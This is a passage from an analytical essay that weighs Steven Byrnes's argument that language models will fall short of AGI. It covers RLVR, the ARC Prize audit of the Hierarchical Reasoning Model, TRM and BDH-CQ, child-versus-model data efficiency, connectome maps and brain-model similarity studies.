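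Liron objected that "similarity" can explain anything. Every mathematical proof uses the same small set of logical rules, so in a sense they are all alike. This is a serious problem for Byrnes, because if he can call any task similar to the training data once a model has succeeded at it, no success can count against him. He needs to name tasks in advance, and he did name one. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language based on strange principles and put none of it online, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be worse than him at using it, though he wasn't completely sure.

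His main example was much less practical. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People on Earth have been in a similar position, and they invented science, technology and a $100 trillion economy. Byrnes doesn't think the models would keep inventing knowledge and building on it. Since a model stops learning once it is released, whatever it discovers afterwards has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. He thinks a model might invent a major mathematical concept if existing work had brought it to the verge of one, but that it couldn't then play with the concept for months and build a new field on it.

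Liron suggested having another process take notes and start a new training run every few days. A commenter on the interview similarly proposed having a million copies of one model each work for a week, then training the next model on the results. The commenter pointed out that humanity also accumulates knowledge by teaching the next generation, not by having any one person learn for thousands of years.

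Byrnes doubted that this would work for long. He argued that training a model on everything it writes wouldn't make it smarter. Training it only on its final conclusions might help a little, but some of those would be wrong, and the model would make more mistakes by relying on them. The commenter replied that models could first check their conclusions through experiments and human review. This seems right wherever good checks exist, and Lean already provides one for mathematics. Byrnes wants to know whether models can create knowledge without such help, since human mathematicians did, but developers trying to reach AGI can use any check they find.

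Byrnes was less certain about the near future than about the sealed box. He would bet against AI replacing 80% of salaried jobs before the next paradigm arrives, but without great confidence, and he said he didn't know whether the remaining gaps would soon close. Liron replied that language models were overcoming some major obstacle every couple of weeks and would probably keep doing so. Byrnes agreed that this was possible.

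### Do their abilities still come from imitation?

Byrnes's argument that language models have a ceiling depends on their abilities coming from imitation. Developers now also use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the major new stage of training in 2025 and said models develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025). Levoso, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argued that the growing share of reinforcement learning should at least make Byrnes less sure that abilities come mostly from imitation.

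Byrnes accepts that RLVR makes a big practical difference, but thinks that imitation contributes far more. In ordinary training, a model learns something from every word. In RLVR, it has to write out a whole attempt to find out whether the answer was right. He estimates that if RLVR used half of the training compute, it might still provide only 0.01% of the information. (His current guess for its share of compute is 20%.)

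He also compares how far each stage raises the chance of solving a problem. Suppose an untrained network has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, imitation raises it to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%. Counting each doubling of the chance as one bit gives:

Imitation: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

RLVR: log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

The numbers are invented, but the 0.1% reflects a finding by Yue and colleagues in 2025. When a model could solve a problem after RLVR, the version without RLVR could usually solve it too within about 1,000 attempts.

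Several commenters replied that some bits matter more than others. One contrasted knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for with being able to reason, and noted that a complete reinforcement learning program can fit in 500 lines of code. Byrnes agreed with most of this. One of his headings had said that an hour of RLVR contributes much less to a model's capabilities, and he changed it to refer only to information. This concession is important because the last 10 bits could turn a model that is useless for research into one that does it well.

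Another commenter asked why companies would use 20% of their compute on something so inefficient. Someone replied that ordinary training has reached steeply diminishing returns, with ten times as much compute removing only about 11% of the remaining avoidable error. How companies allocate compute shows how much they value the next unit of it, not which stage of training produced most of the model's abilities.

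It matters more whether RLVR can teach a model methods that it didn't have at all. In a 2025 paper called *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues claim that it can, if training goes on long enough. Byrnes isn't convinced. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps in a row, and RLVR raises the chance of getting each one right from 10% to 95%. The chance of solving the whole problem changes as follows:

Before: 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

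After: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The model seems to have gained a completely new ability, although it could already take every step. Byrnes says he only skimmed the paper and is open to its claim. For his own position, he draws on a study of models' internal workings, which found that RLVR mainly teaches them when to use methods they already have, such as backtracking. *RL in Name Only* (2025) argues that the usual way of applying reinforcement learning to language models simplifies the problem so much that the special machinery is hardly necessary. This gives some reason to doubt that RLVR is as different as its name suggests.

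Much of this evidence may be out of date. Byrnes warns that the experiments used older, publicly available models, not the companies' best ones. One commenter thought the conclusion was true of early RLVR but explained less and less as training continued. Another pointed out that developers often mix the two methods. For example, a person may give a model hints until it solves a problem, and the developers then train it on the solution with the hints removed. This second commenter guessed that current models still owe more to people than to their own discoveries, but by a much smaller margin than Byrnes thinks.

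Byrnes's other evidence is that models still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language. RLVR generally rewards the answer, not the reasoning, so he would expect the text to drift towards gibberish with enough training. A commenter replied that readable notes don't rule out new ways of thinking, since mathematicians also have insights they can't at first express and then write them up in familiar terms. Byrnes thought both points were true. RLVR could give a model some new ways of thinking without transforming it the way training transformed AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour runs.

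If RLVR started to produce knowledge on that scale, Byrnes would lose his main reason to think that language models will fall short. But he also thinks the brain gets its power from reinforcement learning and planning, so this result would support part of his account of intelligence. Brain-like AGI would be less necessary, but it would also be a more plausible design if the term is used in its broad sense.

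### Which results would count against Byrnes?

If a language model passed Byrnes's test by building a company with $1 billion a year in revenue and no human help, that would be close to decisive evidence against his view. Failure would be much weaker evidence for it, because very few people could pass the test either, and even a capable AI would need time to build the company.

Suppose someone gives language models a 50% chance of reaching AGI. If they are going to reach it, this person thinks there is still a 90% chance that none will have built such a company by the end of 2028. If they aren't, it is certain that none will have. Should 2028 end without one, the 50% becomes:

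(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

Three percentage points is very little for such a demanding test.

Other tests could give an answer sooner. Someone could try Byrnes's invented programming language. Developers could also train a model on a subject that is far from anything people have thought about but where a computer can check the answers. Byrnes says he can't recall a language model mastering such a subject and that the question is still open. Success would suggest that verifiable rewards can replace human data, which his view gives little reason to expect. Liron proposed deleting a large body of human knowledge from the training data and seeing whether a model could learn it again. This would be a more direct test of whether a model can figure things out than any exam on existing knowledge, but developers would have to remove every trace of the answers.

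Commercial success on familiar tasks would be weaker evidence, because Byrnes allows that people and language models may do the same job in different ways, people by figuring it out and models by using what they have already learned. He is most confident about claims that nobody can test in time for the result to be useful. He is sure that language models could not wipe out humanity and also invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He is less sure, but leans towards thinking, that they could not wipe out humanity even if they didn't have to survive afterwards.

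## What have brain research and brain-inspired systems shown so far?

Research on the brain, and on AI systems modelled on it, has so far given only weak reasons to change one's mind about what would replace language models if they fell short. It is still more relevant to that question than the progress of language models, which has little bearing on it. In the brain-inspired system that outsiders have tested most thoroughly, the structure borrowed from the brain contributed little. Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, which suggests that a better learning algorithm exists, though it need not be the brain's. Neuroscientists have mapped a lot of the brain's wiring but have not found out how the cortex learns.

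### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, described HRM, a small network based on the brain. In the cortex, higher areas integrate information over longer periods than lower areas do. HRM therefore has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. In each cycle, the fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once. After two cycles, the slow module gives an answer. An outer loop feeds the result back in for up to 16 rounds so the model can improve its answer.

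HRM had only 27 million parameters (adjustable settings) and trained on about 1,000 puzzles. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's grid puzzles. They reported scores of 34.5% for o3-mini-high, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models at the time, and 21.2% for Claude 3.7.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, checked these claims in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for a model of its size, but only 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without tuning and with less computation. The outer loop made a much bigger difference. One round of refinement added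 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled the score.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed the biological elements altogether. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that alternately revises its working notes and its answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won first prize in the foundation's 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The table shows what individual features contributed. The first two rows are ARC Prize's results for HRM, as Jolicoeur-Martineau reports them, and the others come from tests of TRM on very hard Sudokus.

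| Feature | Test | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer refinement loop | ARC-AGI-1 | 19% | 39% |
| Fast and slow recursion | ARC-AGI-1 | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | Sudoku | 87.4% | 82.4% |
| HRM's training shortcut | Sudoku | 87.4% | 56.5% |

The result in the last row is especially unfavorable to HRM. Backpropagation normally traces an error through every step of a computation, but HRM traces it only through the last step of each module. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues considered it more biologically plausible. In TRM, this shortcut lowered the score by 31 points.

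HRM's outer loop may also have come from neuroscience. Wang and colleagues say that brain rhythms, which regulate when learning happens, inspired the way they train HRM. But ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles one in the Universal Transformer, an existing AI design, so engineers could have found it without studying brain rhythms.

ARC Prize isn't completely neutral, because a researcher at Ndea, Chollet's lab, led the analysis. However, it published its code, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments support the same conclusion. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the two-module structure as inessential, and describes a modified HRM that solves 96.9% of the hard Sudokus, up from 54.5%.

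The scores also exaggerate how much HRM works out for itself. When it answers, it receives a grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the puzzle's worked examples. It has to learn what to do with each code during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle it wasn't trained on. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 puzzles it would face, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after the full training. HRM's count of 27 million parameters also excludes another 449 million in the table that stores the codes. TRM depends on puzzle codes too. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero with a blank or random code, and that 10.75 points of its score came from a vote among 1,000 attempts at altered versions of each puzzle.

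This is only weak evidence against brain-like AGI, since HRM is hardly brain-like in Byrnes's sense. Its modules consist of transformer blocks, it learns to answer by reproducing correct answers, and its only reward teaches it when to stop refining an answer. The evidence is more useful for interpreting such announcements, because it shows that a brain-inspired system can score well without the brain-inspired part being responsible. Checking whether that part matters requires testing the system without it.

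### Newer brain-inspired systems

Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, tried to extend HRM's approach by giving HRM, TRM and a third model an extra state that updates at an intermediate speed, without adding parameters. The new versions showed no consistent advantage. But the team trained on a single graphics processor for much less time than the original developers did, and hardly any version solved any puzzles, so the experiment could not have revealed much of an advantage even if there was one.

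The company Pathway calls its own design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, say that it borrows sparse activity, local interaction, a lasting internal state and continual adjustment. Unlike HRM, their system reads a new puzzle's examples before it answers, and stores what it learns from them in a memory without changing its parameters. With 150 million parameters, it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each took about 0.85 seconds on a processor that rents for about $3 an hour:

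0.85 × $3 ÷ 3,600 ≈ $0.0007

On its lowest setting, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna solved 34.2% of the puzzles at $0.04 each, 57 times the cost of Pathway's system, or about 11 times after OpenAI cut its prices. The comparison favours Pathway because it counts only hardware time for Pathway's system, while OpenAI's price also has to cover the company's other expenses.

The paper describes an independent audit that reproduced the score, but the auditors are among the paper's co-authors. Pathway has also kept the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't test the brain-inspired parts by removing them one at a time, as ARC Prize did with HRM. For now, BDH-CQ is decent evidence that small models other than LLMs can be cheap and fairly capable, but very little evidence that the brain-inspired parts are the reason.

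Engdahl and colleagues also found a clear limit to how well the system generalized. After they showed it how to sort two to four bars by height, it was nearly perfect on rows of up to five bars but sorted only 1 of 24 rows of eight. One example with eight bars raised its success rate to about half. A person who understood the rule would have little trouble with the longer row.

### How much data does a child need?

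The best argument from the brain for a new learning algorithm is probably that people learn from so little. A child hears perhaps a few million words a year from adults. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child's ration of words, rounds this up to 100 million by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio is:

15 trillion ÷ 100 million = 150,000

The true ratio is a little lower because many tokens are only parts of words.

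The BabyLM competition has shown that language models can learn more from 100 million words than ordinary language models did. In the 2023 round, the winners did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. But those tests mainly cover grammar and basic language understanding, not the knowledge or reasoning people want from an AGI. In the 2024 round, entries that used more compute tended to score higher, and none trained on both text and images beat the organisers' own models. Teaching the models easy material first, as people do with children, has brought little improvement.

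*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed attempt to explain the gap without assuming that deep learning lacks an algorithm the brain has. Its author thinks that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest would take more computing power rather than less.

It is unfair to compare a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours with a network that starts from random values, because the teenager has already spent almost two decades learning how objects move and what other people tend to do. Dubey and colleagues (2018) found that much of people's speed at a simple video game also came from prior knowledge. They disguised the game's ladders, monsters and other familiar objects. People normally finished in under two minutes, but with the main visual cues hidden they took more than twenty and moved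 around almost at random.

Children also get far more than words. The author estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second and adds this up to the age of 12:

Child: 1.2 × 10⁷ bits × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

LLM: 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

On these figures, a child receives 15 times as much information as one of the largest text models. The estimate of 4 bits per token accounts for the predictability of text, but the child's total, like LeCun's, still includes a lot of repetition.

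Byrnes replied that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as clever as everyone else. Whether a blind child learns from less data than the LLM depends on how much the other senses supply, which nobody has settled. Byrnes recalled that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain, though he hadn't checked the figure and called the method of calculation controversial. If he is right, a blind child gets less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, about a seventh of what the LLM gets, and is the more efficient learner. The essay's author guesses that the other senses together supply about as much as vision, in which case even a blind child gets more data than the LLM.

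The author's next explanation is that people practise in their heads. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. It did terribly on some others, such as *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration before any reward. There it scored 100 points against the human score of about 70,000. Another program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recordings, practising only inside its own model of the game. Earlier programs used 100 times as much data and did worse.

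Byrnes thinks such programs are useful but not relevant to a comparison with people. Someone replaying yesterday's conversation is mostly not paying attention to the world, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. A commenter asked whether the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes didn't find that plausible but said he had no time to explain why. If the brain did do this, his objection would be much weaker.

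The author also points to size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, and larger models need less data to reach a given level. A standard formula for language models shows how far this explanation can go:

error = E + A ÷ *N*ᵃ + B ÷ *D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model reduces only the middle term. If developers have balanced size and data to get the lowest error for their compute, the last two terms are about equal. Even an infinitely large model would then remove only the middle term, which would let the last one double. With *b* at about 0.37, the amount of data could fall by a factor of:

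2^(1 ÷ 0.37) ≈ 6.5

That is a tiny fraction of 150,000. The saving is larger for a model that is much too small for its data, such as the one in a Tesla, whose computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory. The formula may also fail for networks as large as a brain. But if it holds even roughly, size can't explain much of the difference between children and LLMs, so the essay's explanation has to rest on experience, practice and inborn knowledge.

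Byrnes argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching YouTube, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he thinks somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He agrees that comparing 30 hours of a teenager's driving with everything Waymo has recorded is unfair, and says he never made that argument.

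The author agrees that a few ideas are still missing but expects them to resemble existing ones. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some familiar additions, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Two years is still far more than 30 hours, and the program would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

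Sample efficiency is therefore moderate evidence that people can improve on today's learning algorithms, but much weaker evidence that the improvement will come from the cortex. The pieces the essay lists as missing (world models, replay of past experience, continual learning) are things the brain does, which supports brain-like AGI in the broad sense. But engineers built Dreamer and EfficientZero without knowing how the cortex works, and they could add the same pieces to a language model. The essay also concludes that training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times more compute than the best gaming card could supply. This does little to weaken Byrnes's low estimate, which he bases mainly on how much computation the brain does, not on how little data it needs.

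### What wiring maps leave out

If the cortex contains the missing algorithm, one way to look for it is to map the brain's neurons and their connections. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

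Maps of neural wiring show which neurons connect and roughly how large each connection is. They come from dead tissue at a single moment, so they don't show how connections change when the animal learns. They also miss most of the chemical signals that spread between cells without using synapses. Looking for a learning algorithm in these maps is like trying to work out how a company trained a language model from the model's parameters alone.

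A wiring map can still be very useful for circuits that evolution shaped in detail. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a model of its motion vision. They didn't know the strengths of the connections, so they estimated them by training the model to detect motion. The model then predicted behaviour that other researchers had measured in many types of fly neuron. But they trained it with standard deep learning methods, so its success is weak evidence about how a brain learns. In Byrnes's terms, this part of the fly is also more like the Steering Subsystem than the cortex.

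The theory behind a program called Monty is the best candidate for an exception among the theories of the cortex that Byrnes says have produced only toys. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes Monty, which is based on the ideas of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle and of Jeff Hawkins, one of the paper's co-authors. On their theory, the cortex consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column, and each column learns complete models of objects by moving a sensor, such as a fingertip, over an object and storing what it senses at each location. Several columns can then vote on what the object is.

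Monty works this way in software. It learns by linking things that occur together, without backpropagation, and its changes are so local that learning a new object doesn't overwrite the old ones. This makes it closer to brain-like AGI in the narrow sense than HRM or BDH-CQ. Leadholm and colleagues tested it on recognising household objects and judging their orientation, and report that it learns quickly and performs well with objects in new positions.

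They also call it "nascent", and *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes it as a simple first version. Monty follows the outline of a theory of the cortex but doesn't reproduce its neurons, and it has no reward system yet. Hawkins believes that the same mechanism handles mathematics and other abstract subjects, but recognising a mug is far from doing mathematics. Monty shows that a theory of the cortex can produce a working program, which is slightly more than Byrnes credits the field with. It doesn't show that the theory is right, because a program could recognise mugs in many other ways.

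Theories of how different parts of the brain work together face the same problem. According to global workspace theory, specialised parts of the brain compete to put information into a small shared space that all of them can access. Several groups have built this into AI systems, but Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main developers, calls it "barely a theory" in Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. He hopes that engineers will work out the details for neuroscientists, whereas Byrnes expects neuroscience to help engineers.

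### The 100,000 papers

Byrnes's claim about the 100,000 papers is based on the idea that neuroscientists have already measured a great deal, such as which layers of the cortex connect to which and when particular cells fire. Engineers can't use these facts now because nobody knows what the parts are for. If a theory showed that a certain connection carried an error signal, engineers could learn something about how to build it from every old measurement of that connection.

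This has happened in biology before. Around 1950, Erwin Chargaff found that DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and equal amounts of guanine and cytosine. Nobody could explain why until 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that these molecules pair up inside a double helix. Chargaff's measurements almost immediately became evidence for that structure.

No rival design has a backlog of papers like this, which is an advantage for the brain-like route. But the papers help only after somebody has had the main idea. Until then, they count against the route, because 100,000 of them have not been enough to reveal that idea. The claim is therefore better evidence about how quickly brain-like AGI would improve than about whether it would come first.

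It may not be very quick either. At an hour per paper and 2,000 working hours a year, reading them all would take:

100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50 person-years

That is more than the 0 to 30 person-years that Byrnes allows between the first impressive results and superintelligence. But researchers would skip most of the papers, and language models could search them in days. Someone would still have to decide which results to trust when laboratories disagree, and most neuroscientists did not design their experiments to answer engineering questions.

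### Do language models already resemble the brain?

Some studies seem to suggest that language models already learn as the brain does. If so, brain-like AGI would hardly be a separate route. In a typical experiment, people read sentences in a brain scanner, and researchers give the same sentences to a language model. They then fit a formula that predicts the activity of each small region of the brain from the model's internal activity, and test it on sentences they had set aside. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way. For one set of recordings, the best models predicted almost all the variation in brain activity that could be predicted, given the noise in the data.

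A model can easily score well on this measure for the wrong reasons. Schrimpf's team found that even untrained networks with random values predicted some of the brain activity. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in 2024 and noticed that scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. When neighbouring scans were split between the data used to fit the predictions and the data used to test them, a trivial formula that used only the scans' timing did better than the language models.

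Even a genuine match between a brain and a language model would not require them to share a learning algorithm. Scientific American describes a translation method in which researchers train one network on English and another on French. Each network arranges its words in a kind of cloud, with related words close together. The two clouds have almost the same shape because both languages describe the same world, so rotating one cloud to fit the other puts "love" on top of "amour". A brain and a language model could come to resemble each other for the same reason, even if they learned differently.

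HRM is a good example of a resemblance that turned out not to matter much. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions the activity of each module varied in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Equal variation in three directions gives a PR of 3, and variation in only one gives 1. After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow module had a PR of 89.95 and its fast module had 30.22, a ratio of about 3. The ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM had a ratio close to 1, so the pattern came from learning. Wang and colleagues suggested that HRM had "discovered a fundamental organizational principle", though they stressed that their evidence was correlational. TRM later solved far more Sudokus without separate slow and fast networks.

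These comparisons also cover only part of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife and a language model to a very good corkscrew. Even a perfect match in the regions that process language would not explain how people plan, explore and learn from mistakes, the areas where Byrnes thinks language models fall short. The studies are therefore very weak evidence in either direction.

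The study of the mind has contributed to language models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was impressed by how people can concentrate on one thing and ignore everything else, and built a similar filter into neural networks in the early 2010s. Ignoring some words completely would have interfered with backpropagation, so he and others made the filter give them less weight instead. This "soft attention" became the key part of the transformer. This history supports a hybrid approach, because engineers took one idea from the mind, adapted it to their own methods and left the rest.

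### Who is working on brain-based designs?

At least three organisations say they are working on designs based on the brain. The Thousand Brains Project wants to build AI on "the operating principles of the neocortex". Of the three, it comes closest to looking for the algorithm Byrnes has in mind. Sapient presents HRM as a step towards general-purpose reasoning. Pathway plans to extend its design to language and mathematics, and borrows from biology only what it finds useful. LeCun's and Silver's companies are pursuing designs that are brain-like in the broad sense.

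Their existence shows that some people consider the approach promising enough to work on full time, but it is weak evidence about whether they will succeed. Byrnes says people have already spent billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. A brain-inspired label also attracts attention whether or not the brain has much to do with the results. Discussions of HRM on X had over 4 million views by the time ARC Prize published its analysis.

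A lack of funding would be equally weak evidence against the brain-like route. If Byrnes is right that the decisive experiments are cheap, an unknown group could make the discovery. Most AI funding goes to language models because they already bring in revenue, and it would go there even if investors thought a brain-like system would eventually replace them.

Money affects which ideas get a fair test. Neri and colleagues couldn't train their models long enough to find out whether an extra level of recursion helps. They describe a larger experiment that would settle the question, with several training runs for each version and success criteria fixed in advance.
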